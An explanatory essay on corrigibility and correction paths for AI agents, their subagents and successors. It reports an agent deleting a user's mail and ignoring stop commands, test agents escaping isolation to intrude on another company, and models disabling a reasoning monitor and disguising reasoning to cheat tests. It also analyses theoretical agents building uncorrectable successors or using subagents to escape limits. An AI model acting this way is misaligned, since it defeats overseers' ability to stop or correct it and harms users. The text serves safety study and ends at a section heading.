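# Keeping AI systems correctable when they plan, use tools, delegate, are replaced or modify themselves

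## What a correction path is and what it means for one to survive

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools such as a command line, a browser or a mailbox. People who run an agent can correct it by stopping the program, giving it new instructions, or restoring what it changed from a backup. But an agent also starts background processes, stores notes that steer its later work, hands tasks to other agents, and sometimes is replaced by a newer version. It is an open problem whether someone who can correct the original agent can also correct all of these. The theory of corrigibility (the property of accepting, and not working against, correction and shutdown by authorised people) covers part of this problem, and security engineering, human-factors research and law cover other parts.

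Suppose a software team puts a coding agent to work on its files and gives it two rules, to ask before deleting anything and to halt on command. The agent writes a plan, calls tools, and keeps notes because the job involves more text than its model can take in at once. While it keeps running, it hands parts of the task to two other agents, called subagents, one to tidy the tests and one to update the documentation. After a month the team upgrades to a newer model, and this successor takes over the notes and the unfinished work. Both rules held on the first day and nobody has revoked them, but it is far from obvious that either still holds for the test-tidying subagent or the upgraded agent.

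Something similar happened to Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, in February 2026. She had told OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, to confirm before acting on her mailbox, but it began deleting her mail. Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* includes her later message to the agent, in which she said she could not get it to stop until she had killed every process on the machine.

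### The links of the path

A correction path is the whole chain by which a human decision to stop, change or undo takes effect on a running system. Six links make it up:

1. Someone can see the problem.
2. That person has the authority to act.
3. They can send a command.
4. The command reaches the running process.
5. The process obeys.
6. The effect in the world ends, or someone reverses it.

A correction path fails if any one of its six links is missing. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use the term "pseudo-options" for means that only seem to let a person influence a system, such as a stop button that malfunctions. Yue had the first three links, since she could see the deletions, the mailbox was hers, and she typed her commands. The fourth or fifth link broke. Her messages may have waited unread while the program ran, or the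 model may have read them and carried on anyway. Killing the processes was a separate path that ran through the operating system and didn't require the model to obey. So a broken link defeats only the path it belongs to, and a system may have other paths. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues for redundant channels on similar grounds.

The human links in a correction path are easier to overlook. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer needs causal power over the system, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the knowledge requirement into three steps. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Users of agents often don't have the information available. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collects users' accounts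 of failures in how agents plan, spend resources, exercise authority and describe their own actions, and concludes that users may lack the visibility to recognise such failures. These accounts probably undercount the failures, since users can only report what they noticed.

People can leave even a complete correction path unused. Perez recounts the death of a man who fell at the bottom of a station escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button beside them. The people who hold the path's different links may also not know of each other. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face saw the intrusion and fended it off without knowing its source. OpenAI, which had command of the agents, traced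 the attack to them four days later.

Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 publicly recorded incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the obstacle in informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, because nobody had clear authority to intervene. For physical harms and agentic systems, it was mostly a lack of technical capacity. The sample includes only harms that became public, so it misses stops that came early enough to prevent harm, and the 80 per cent figure is a poor measure of how well stops work in general. The split between missing authority and missing capacity is more useful, because it suggests that the familiar legal remedy, a required button, addresses only part of the chain. Under the EU's AI Act, people must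 be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but, as Perez complains, the Act does not specify who may press it, when, or what counts as a safe state.

### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a crude measure when nothing better exists. The product is zero if any of the three rates is zero. If monitoring covers 90 per cent of an agent's actions, catches 80 per cent of the violations among them, and someone repairs half of what it catches, the product is 0.36.

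They mainly want to distinguish two terms that regulators often use interchangeably. They use "control" for operational measures that apply before or during an action, such as a sandbox, a programmed limit or a person who approves each step. "Oversight" happens after the fact or belongs to policy and governance, and includes log audits, accident reviews and liability. For the coding agent, a file system that blocks any deletion without approval is control, while a weekly review of the deletion log is oversight. If the agent deletes forty files on Monday and the reviewer reads the log on Friday, the reviewer can only repair the damage or prevent a repetition. They conclude that oversight meant to prevent harm has to end in an act of control.

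Gaube and colleagues define human oversight more broadly, as monitoring plus intervening, which includes halting a system. Manheim and Homewood themselves concede that a factory line with a quality inspector fits either description, depending on where one draws the system's boundary. Still, the narrower usage is better for an agent's offshoots. A subagent may stay visible in the logs long after anyone could stop it, and using one word for both monitoring and stopping would hide the fact that the ability to stop it has been lost.

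A rule like "ask before deleting" becomes enforceable once someone turns it into an oversight predicate, a condition that a person or a program can check when an action is about to happen. "A named person has approved this deletion" qualifies, but "the agent is being careful" doesn't, because no fact available at that moment settles it. Despite its name, an oversight predicate is a form of control in Manheim and Homewood's sense, because the check comes before the action.

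### Stopping, redirecting and rolling back

A person who intervenes may want the agent to stop, do something different, or undo its changes, and each of these requires different mechanisms.

Stopping an agent ends further action and can work without the agent's cooperation, as it did for Yue. But stopping can also cause damage. Perez points to chemical plants, where the law requires an orderly shutdown because an abrupt halt can cause the release that the operators feared. If the team kills its coding agent halfway through moving a directory, the files are left split between the old location and the new one.

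Redirecting a process requires more than killing it, because the process has to keep running, take in the new instruction and act on it. The person therefore depends entirely on the process obeying, which killing it does not require.

Rolling back returns a system or its surroundings to an earlier state. It requires a record of that state and an effect that someone can reverse. Deleting source files usually meets both conditions, but sending a message to a customer does not. According to *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), shutdown can stop only activity still under the evaluator's control, and may not be able to undo a change to another organisation's system. Rolling back also does not replace stopping the agent, because an agent that is still running may delete the restored files again.

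### Descendants and preservation

A descendant is anything that acts because an earlier system acted: a tool process, a subagent, a copy, a replacement or a modified version. A lineage is a system and its descendants, in the order they arose. The coding agent's lineage includes the test program it launched on Tuesday, both subagents, anything these launched, and the upgraded agent.

One member can differ from the next in many ways. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat an agent as a configured system S = (M, H, E, U): the model, the harness (the code that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and permissions), the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. The team's upgrade replaces M. Shortening the notes changes what H feeds to M. A subagent may run on the same M inside a fresh H with its own prompt and credentials. A correction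 path can depend on all four parts, so a team that tests only the new model leaves the other three untested. Zhu and Cai also distinguish conversation context, memory, task records, learned skills and durable authority as different kinds of persistence. A subagent can therefore inherit the permission to delete without inheriting the rule about asking first.

Preservation has an exact meaning. Let P be a property such as "asks before deleting", and let a step lead from a system x to something it produces, y. The step preserves P if y has P whenever x had it:

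P(x) ⇒ P(y).

The property P survives a lineage only if every step on every branch preserves it. If the first member has P and each step preserves it, then by induction every member has it. If one step loses P, perfect copies of the resulting agent will also lack it.

The definition requires nothing of a system that lacked P from the start. Copying an agent that never asks before deleting files counts as preserving P, because there was no P to lose. The definition also doesn't specify which P is worth having. The coding agent might always ask before deleting a file itself, but still launch a script that deletes hundreds without asking. A useful property has to cover what a system sets in motion as well as what it does directly.

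A change of use can break a property too, even if every component stays the same. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety design assumes that somebody aboard could take the wheel. If only children are aboard, that safeguard fails. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that the AI Act makes a similar tacit assumption, that systems have clear bounds at deployment and fairly stable risks afterwards. They judge this assumption brittle for systems that act and adapt on their own.

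Small chances of loss at each handoff compound quickly. Suppose the rule survives each handoff with probability p, independently of the others, so that it survives n handoffs with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.99, the rule's chance of surviving falls below one half at the 69th handoff and is about 0.37 after 100. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving all 100, p would have to be about 0.9999.

Measured rates can be far lower than 0.99. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) studies compaction, which replaces the older part of an overlong conversation with a summary. In 44 real coding sessions, one compaction kept around 81 per cent of the 269 constraints users had given. If every compaction kept the same share of the remaining constraints, a constraint would survive three compactions with probability 0.53 and ten with probability 0.12. The sample is small, and a language model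 judged which constraints had survived.

The same data show why assuming independence is a simplification. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times more often than specifications of what to build, so a rule like "ask before deleting" is less likely to survive than the average suggests. Survival also varied between models. In a benchmark with three rules against cheating, GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 rules per compaction, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. When survival rates vary between lineages, multiplying the average rate gives the wrong answer. If half of all lineages never lose the rule and half keep it with probability 0.98 per step, the average is 0.99 per step. After a hundred steps the rule survives in about 57 per cent of lineages, rather than the 37 per cent that multiplying the average would give, but in only 13 per cent of the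 worse half. Losses can also share a cause, since one wrong permission setting can cut off every subagent at once. A harness that rereads the original rule from a safe place can repair an earlier loss.

### Three kinds of loss

When the team finds that a file was deleted without its agreement, the descendant responsible may resist correction, may never have received the rule, or may be out of the team's reach. These problems need very different repairs, and the team can't tell from the missing file alone which one it has.

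"Does not want" here means that a system's goals or training lead it to act against correction. Perez observes that a train resists stopping only through momentum, whereas a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism that would halt it and act to defeat it. An upgraded coding agent with a strong drive to finish its tasks might move its work to another server when it reads that a halt is coming. Such a system attacks the fifth link, and it can also attack the first by corrupting the evidence people would use to decide whether to stop it.

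A descendant agent can escape correction because nobody told it about the correction. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes how delegation goes wrong through misread mandates, authority that spreads beyond its scope and behaviour that nobody can adequately observe. None of these failures requires self-interest on the agent's part, and each further level of delegation creates more opportunities for them. One way they happen is constraint drift, in which a rule stops governing what an agent does, though it may still be written down somewhere.

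In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a simulated environment to test what happens when an operator's constraints are missing from an agent's working context. In some runs they removed prohibitions from the context but kept them in force. They also varied the pressure to finish and whether the environment offered a forbidden action at all. The agent could always complete the task in a permitted way. Across five models, agents that lacked the rule and had the opportunity to break it did so in 55 per cent of runs in six domains of work, and in 62 per cent in ten others. When the rule was put back in the context, the rate in those ten domains fell to zero. Because the researchers removed the rules deliberately, the experiment does not measure how often such losses occur.

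The zero result may not hold in other settings either. In a mailbox test in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent told to wait for permission made unauthorised deletions in 30 per cent of sessions after a compaction. Restating the order reduced this to 13 per cent. A descendant therefore needs to be told the rule, but may still break it.

The third kind of loss can occur even when the descendant would have obeyed. An agent may already have delegated work, scheduled an action for later or launched a program that runs independently, and *Safe AI Evaluation* stresses that stopping the agent does not necessarily stop any of these. If a task is set to start when the agent's regular signal ceases, stopping the agent will trigger it, so the operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) therefore pairs the ability to interrupt individual agents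 with reliable tracking of every subprocess they have started or delegated.

Established practice does not yet cover retiring an agent, which includes ending its subagents and background tasks and revoking its credentials. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the product of a meeting of researchers, companies and governments, counts interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents but leaves retirement to future work. If the team halts its coding agent at six in the evening, a clean-up script that the agent scheduled that afternoon can still run at midnight and delete the old test files. The script contains no model that could be trained or instructed to stop, so someone would have to know about it and cancel it.

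## Why an agent may build successors that cannot be corrected

The coding agent's clean-up script keeps running after the halt because nobody thought of it. An agent that can design its own replacement could leave out the stop command deliberately, because a successor that people can stop may be slightly less useful for the agent's goal.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave this problem its standard form. They ask four things of a corrigible agent. It tolerates or helps attempts to alter it or turn it off, it does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself. To make the problem small enough for mathematics, they reduced correction to a single shutdown button and the agent to a maximiser of a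 utility function U, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. They wanted a U that meets five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
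5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function U that meets all five desiderata, and Nayebi (2026) still uses the list as the definition of corrigibility. An agent can obey its own shutdown button and still fail the desideratum on successors. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. If that software ignores the button, pressing it will stop the agent but not the machinery.

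### The argument and its premises

The reasoning that leads to an uncorrectable successor is short:

1. The agent ranks its possible actions by how well they serve its goal.
2. A successor that people can correct serves the goal slightly less well than one they can't.
3. Nothing in the goal counts the successor's correctability in its favour.
4. Therefore the agent builds the successor that people can't correct.

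Suppose the coding agent expects 95 points of finished work from a successor with a working stop command and 100 from one without. The gap may come from the time it takes to write and test the stop command, or from the chance that someone will use it. An agent that counts only points will build the successor without the stop command. It would do this without any hostility towards the team, and even if the gap were a hundredth of a point.

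Ranking every action by one goal is an idealisation. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a preprint, argues that an agent with a settled goal has reason to treat human oversight as a drawback, and sets out what the idealisation requires. One requirement is that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. An agent with a gap in its preferences would not trade either successor for the other, and the argument does not apply to it. Such an agent is hard to build, however. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post, argues that a one-dimensional reward signal presumably can't train such gaps into an agent, and that incomplete preferences tend to become complete.

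Clark also concedes that there is dispute over how many real systems hold a settled goal, and that an incentive of unknown size is not enough to predict what a system will do. The philosopher Gallow, whom Clark cites as a critic, holds that an agent with randomly chosen desires would have only a bias towards the usual instrumental aims. He gives no better than even odds that it would act to promote its own survival. He does find a bias towards preserving the agent's desires, which matters more than survival when the agent is designing a successor.

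The weakest premise is that making a successor correctable takes extra effort. The easiest successor to build is often an exact copy, and if the original has been trained to halt on command, removing that training would take extra work. But much of a correction path lies in the harness rather than the model, and an agent that starts a copy of its model outside the harness leaves those parts behind with no extra work. Correctability can also benefit the agent. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that takes extra trouble to make a subagent corrigible because this helps convince the programmers that the agent itself is corrigible. That incentive lasts only as long as the programmers check. An agent that expects to make mistakes has a more lasting incentive, since people who can stop its successor may catch some of them. Clark's argument excludes this case by assuming a "settled" agent, which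 sees no corrective value in oversight, whether for its goal or for its own competence.

Designers can try to remove the remaining premise by writing correctability into the goal. The obvious way is to penalize the agent for building anything without a stop command. With a penalty of 10 points, the uncorrectable successor yields 90, so the agent picks the alternative that yields 95. But a successor whose stop command takes a day to work might yield 99 and escape the penalty, and so might a set of scheduled scripts that the penalty's definition of a successor doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues reject penalties because the agent still gains from the outcome the designers meant to rule out, so it has an incentive to search for versions of it that they failed to describe. These researchers wanted a goal that never leads the agent to search for such loopholes.

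### Utility indifference

The main candidate was utility indifference, adapted from a technique of Stuart Armstrong's. It combines a utility function U_N, which represents the normal goal, with another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The agent takes a first action a₁, such as building a successor. The programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts once more.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. If U_S offers less than U_N, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If it offers more, the agent gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Utility indifference makes the two cases equal by adding a compensation term to U_S:

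f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

E is the expected value, given the agent's first action and whether someone presses the button. The term f adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from U_S. Once someone has pressed the button, the agent can no longer affect f, so it does best by maximising U_S, which means shutting down. Before that, it expects the same total utility whether or not someone presses the button, so it will give up nothing to make a press more or less likely.

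The problem arises when a₁ is the choice of a successor. Let U_S be 0 for a clean shutdown and −1,000 if the successor keeps running after the shutdown command.

| | Successor with a stop command | Successor without one |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses the button | 95 | 100 |
| U_S if somebody presses it | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation f | 95 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses it | 95 | 100 |

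The agent gets 95 from the first successor and 100 from the second, whether or not anyone presses the button, so it builds the second. A worse disaster after a press would not change this choice, because the compensation would rise to match. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent will accept any loss in U_S for any gain in U_N, however small.

Dropping the compensation f doesn't help, because it restores the agent's motive to jam the button along with its motive to build a successor that stops. Suppose the chance of a press is 10 per cent and the agent can't influence it. The stoppable successor is then worth 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 0 = 85.5, and the unstoppable one 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so the agent builds the stoppable one. But if it can jam the button by losing 5 points, it will do so and build the unstoppable successor, for a total of 100 − 5 = 95.

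Indifference has a further defect, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5, but the agent could also build a small arm that presses the button on tails. Because of the compensation, the agent values every action at what it expects from U_N given that the button is not pressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values the arm at 10 and builds it. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might do something destructive after every setback so that people would press the button.

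Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypotheticals might fix this defect. They were less hopeful about fixing the failure with successors, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. Armstrong's own version avoids that failure but makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs, so it accepts bad gambles.

The desiderata themselves cause part of the difficulty. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button will build the successor worth 100, because a U_N maximiser would. To keep its successors stoppable, the agent has to give up some of its normal goal, and the list doesn't specify how much. Giving stoppability absolute priority is a bad answer, since the agent might then spend enormous resources checking again and again that it could still shut down. Later designs accept some loss on the normal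 goal or restrict the setting. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) adds a safety layer to a utility maximiser and proves that it works within a specified model, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the single reward with several ranked ones.

### Limits that bind only the agent

Designers could also leave the agent's goal unchanged and restrict what it may do or use. Armstrong argued in a 2015 forum post, *The subagent problem is really hard*, that such limits are easy to escape through subagents. An agent that must reach a result within a fixed number of computer cycles can build a subagent with the same aim but no such limit. A satisficer, an agent designed to stop at "good enough", can reach its target by building a maximiser. Switching off the original agent then achieves little. If the software team caps its coding agent's spending,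 the agent can escape the cap by starting a helper that bills a different account.

An agent that accepts correction may still build subagents that don't. Armstrong points out that if people might change an agent's goals tomorrow, the agent has no reason today to build subagents that will follow tomorrow's goals. This problem affects redirecting subagents more than stopping them, because a subagent could stop when told to and still ignore every new instruction.

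A ban on subagents would have to define them. Armstrong asks whether a corporation counts, or an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), he warns that an imperfect definition gives the agent an excuse to build something just outside it. He saw more promise in limiting the agent's total influence on the world, because that limit could apply whether the agent acted directly or through something it built.

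Impact measures penalise an agent for changing the world too much. Armstrong's 2020 *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows that subagents can defeat some of these measures. In its example, a robot on a grid earns a reward for reaching a blue button. To limit the robot's power, the designers penalise changes in how easily it could reach a red button. They measure each change against what would have happened if the robot had done nothing on that turn.

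The robot assembles a helper from nearby parts, programs it to do nothing for two turns and then pursue the robot's goal, and switches it on. None of these steps changes how quickly the robot itself could reach the red button, so none incurs a penalty. The robot then stands still permanently, which by definition incurs no penalty, while the helper can act without any restriction.

A stricter comparison, with a world in which the robot had never acted, closes part of the gap. If the helper is about to press the red button, the robot's prospects of seeing it pressed improve and the penalty applies. But the helper can still walk right past the button without triggering the penalty, which the robot itself could not do. The helper avoids the penalty only if it ignores the robot's orders, because an obedient helper would count as part of the robot's own power. The penalty therefore gives the robot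 a reason to build helpers it can't command, and people can't stop such a helper by correcting the robot.

Penalties for losing power work better. If the robot gives its only pair of legs to an independent helper, it becomes less able to reach the red button and is penalized. Armstrong worked these cases out by hand in a toy grid world, so they prove that the loophole exists but not how often a real agent would find it. His general diagnosis, which doesn't depend on the grid, is that an agent can restrict its own abilities to avoid a penalty based on what it could do later. One commenter considered removing the comparison with inaction, but saw that the agent would then have an incentive to keep people from becoming too capable, because the measure doesn't distinguish people from subagents.

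### Uncertainty about the goal

All of this assumes that the agent takes its goal as given. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead considers a robot that tries to maximise what a human values but is unsure what that is. The robot has a plan, and it can carry it out at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch.

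Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows the plan's value and decides rationally, she allows the plan only if it is good, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot leaves the switch alone because the human's decision gives it information about the plan's value.

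The result depends on both the robot's uncertainty and the human's judgement. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting is worth 6 − 10q, which beats acting at once only while q is below 0.4. A robot that is certain the plan is worth +10 expects 10(1 − q) from waiting, and so prefers to bypass a human who errs at all. When the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that its incentive to wait is

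Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

E[π′] measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the plan's real value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrides the robot's best guess. Δ rises with the robot's uncertainty and the human's discernment, so it is lower when the robot has a strong opinion or the human overrides it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

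The game's logic also applies to successors. Suppose a successor without a stop command is worth 100 if the agent has understood its task and −100 if it hasn't. A successor with a stop command is worth 95 if the agent has understood the task and 0 if it hasn't, because people then stop the successor. An agent that is 90 per cent confident that it has understood expects 80 from the first and 85.5 from the second, so it builds the second. Here correctability serves the goal, so the premise that nothing in the goal favours it is false.

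At 99 per cent confidence the figures are 98 and about 94, and the agent builds the other one. The two are equal at about 95 per cent confidence. The protection therefore wears off as the agent learns, or comes to believe it has learned. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of the four people who wrote *Corrigibility* worked, make a similar objection, which they call "fully updated deference". *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. Its doubts about the colour give it no reason to reconsider the paperclips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise a related limit. In their game the switch is the robot's only source of information, and a robot with other sources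 might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

Keeping the agent permanently unsure also has a drawback. In the simulations, a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants produces less value, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises what seems the most serious objection, that the robot may be uncertain about the wrong things. In the paper's game, a risky option is worth 2 or −50 to the human with equal probability, and a safe option is worth 1. In a tenth of games, a programming error flips a sign in the robot's reward function, so that the risky option appears to be worth 2 or 54. The robot is still uncertain, as the theory requires, but every value it considers possible favours the risky option, so it ignores the human's advice and, later, the instruction to shut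 down. The human loses 50 points in 5 per cent of games, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points, more than the 2 points that the game can yield at best.

Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown instruction fixes the problem in this game and gives the human an expected score of 0.9 points, but the fix fails if the robot can take a route on which the button doesn't work. Carey observes that the same mathematics describes an agent that removes the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown, and concludes that a simple form of utility indifference also fails to preserve shutdown behavior in subagents. People need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about, but an agent's uncertainty covers only the mistakes that someone thought to include.

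Later work states these conditions more exactly but does not remove them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which an agent of this type shuts down when it should. These include that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, that the agent knows what the human observes, and that the agent's decision to shut down causes the shutdown. An agent whose subagents keep running after it decides to stop fails the last condition, even if it is willing to shut down.

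### Trusting a successor one can't simulate

The figures of 95 and 100 assume that the agent can predict how each successor will perform. If the successor is more capable than the agent, the agent can't work through its decisions in advance and needs another reason to expect them to serve the agent's goal. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this the problem of robust delegation. Each side holds all the power in one sense, since the initial agent decides what the successor will be and the successor is much more intelligent. People face the same problem when they build an AI system, as does an AI system that builds a better one or an agent that changes as it learns. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals stable over time.

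Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied a version of this in 2013, in work that Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. An agent "tiles" if it approves the construction of agents much like itself, with similar goals, which approve further ones in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They modelled agents that act only on proof, and ran into an obstacle that follows from a theorem the logician Löb published in 1955:

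1. The agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule.
2. It can't list the successor's future actions, so it can't check them one by one. It needs a general guarantee that whenever T proves an action safe, the action is safe.
3. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if P is provable in T, then P is true", T also proves P itself. In symbols, with □ for "is provable", □(□P → P) → □P.
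4. If T proved the guarantee for every action, it would therefore prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.
5. So an agent with a sound T can't prove the guarantee. It can prove one for a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor would need a still weaker one for its own successor.

The obstacle arises even if the successor is perfectly reliable, because the agent can't prove this by the standard it uses for everything else. Relaxing that standard creates another risk. Demski and Garrabrant describe the procrastination paradox, in which agents that trust their future selves without a reason put a task off forever, because each expects a later self to do it.

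No deployed language-model agent waits for a proof before it acts, so the Löbian obstacle limits what designers could guarantee about a line of successors more than it explains how present systems behave. Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he gave no positive result. A sketch of basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility did not appear until *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025).

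A complete theory of tiling would explain how an agent can pass on its goals unchanged, but it would not by itself make successors correctable. If the original goals give no weight to correctability, the successors' goals will not either. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar gap in quantilization, a proposed safety method in which an agent picks at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of a trusted set of actions instead of taking the very best. This limits the harm from a badly specified goal, but the agent has no special reason to build successors that also quantilize.

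An agent that can't verify its successor has its own reason to include a stop command, since the successor might pursue a different goal. A correctable successor could then be worth more than 95 to the agent, perhaps more than 100. But the command only has to work for the agent to serve that purpose, and the software team would still be unable to use it.

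## Goals designed to pass correctability on to descendants

The software team needs its coding agent to keep a working stop command, both in itself and in whatever it builds. An agent with an ordinary goal has a reason not to do this, because it achieves less of that goal each time the team uses the command. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) proposes rewarding the agent for a prediction that leaves out this loss.

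### Rewarding a prediction instead of an outcome

The transformation turns almost any goal into one that accepts updates, meaning changes to the goal, with shutdown counted among them. It has four steps:

1. The designers let the agent refuse updates at no cost. Every action then comes in two versions, one that refuses updates and one that accepts them.
2. For each action, the agent predicts the total reward it would earn under its original goal if it refused updates.
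3. The agent receives that prediction as its reward immediately, whichever version it chooses, and gives no weight to later rewards. This makes it "myopic".
4. The agent gets a small bonus for choosing the version that accepts updates.

The new reward is

R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q_G(s, a₀) + δ · 1[i = 1].

Here s is the situation and a is the action, with i = 1 if the agent accepts updates and i = 0 if it refuses them. Q_G(s, a₀) is the prediction from step 2, and δ is the bonus.

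Suppose the coding agent expects 100 points from finishing its job, and the bonus is 1 point. The chance of a halt would lose it 50 points on average, while disabling the halt command first would take time worth 2 points.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the job, refusing a halt | 100 | 100 |
| Finish the job, accepting a halt | 50 | 101 |
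| Disable the command first, refusing a halt | 98 | 98 |
| Disable the command first, accepting a halt | 98 | 99 |

Under the original goal, the agent refuses to halt. If the designers only ban refusal, the agent disables the halt command, because doing so scores 98 rather than 50. After the goal is transformed, the agent's best option is to carry on with the job and halt if told to.

The agent earns the bonus whether or not anyone tries to halt it, so it has no reason to provoke a halt. This also removes the incentive to manage the news in the way the agent with the coin and the button-pressing arm did. Whichever way the coin lands, a transformed agent values each action by the points it would expect if it refused the update, so the arm is worth 5 points, the same as watching the coin.

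Hudson proves that an agent with the transformed goal accepts updates, and that until someone first requests one, it pursues its original goal as well as it did before the transformation. The proof covers any goal that places no value on which goal the agent has. It also assumes that an action has the same effects whatever goal the agent has. This assumption can fail if people treat correctable agents differently, but Hudson expects such agents to benefit, because people will be more willing to cooperate with them.

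The protection extends only to channels that the designers have designated for updates. A transformed agent still loses reward if someone stops it by another route, so it has a reason to block that route. When Summer Yue killed every process on her computer, she used a route that designers might easily have left off the list. Designers would have to designate emergency routes as well as official ones. They would also have to make sure that blocking a channel always has some downside for the agent, because the transformation does not discourage blocking that has none.

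### What the experiments tested

Hudson tested the transformation in two small grid worlds and on language models. In the first grid world, an agent must cross two tiles to reach its target, and each tile shuts the agent down with probability 0.9 unless the agent has pressed a button that disables that tile. Only one tile belongs to the designated channel, and the intended behaviour is to disable the other. With both tiles active, transformed agents accepted the designated shutdown in 89 per cent of 64 training runs, close to the maximum for a signal that arrives 90 per cent of the time. Agents with ordinary training accepted it in 6 per cent of runs, and agents offered a large reward for shutting down accepted it in 9 per cent. Agents that could not refuse the signal never accepted a shutdown, and in 62.5 per cent of runs they pressed the button that prevented it.

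In the second grid world, an agent collects fruit, and picking supervised pieces usually triggers an update that makes it collect only ripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted an update in 95 to 98 per cent of tests, compared with about 5 per cent for ordinary agents. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well when fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74 per cent when fruit was scarce. Agents that could not refuse updates picked at least 30 per cent fewer ripe fruit and learned to avoid the supervised pieces, just as agents forced to obey in the first world learned to avoid receiving the order.

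In the language-model experiment, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo each received 64 programming problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating. The prompt included a warning that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected an intention to cheat, along with a command for disabling the monitor. When their goal was to pass without getting caught, the models disabled the monitor in 73 per cent of cases. With the transformed goal they did so in 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But the transformed prompt included an instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the drop may show little more than that the models followed an instruction. They still cheated in 92 per cent of cases, as intended, because the transformation changes only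 how an agent responds to correction.

### Extending the transformation to successors

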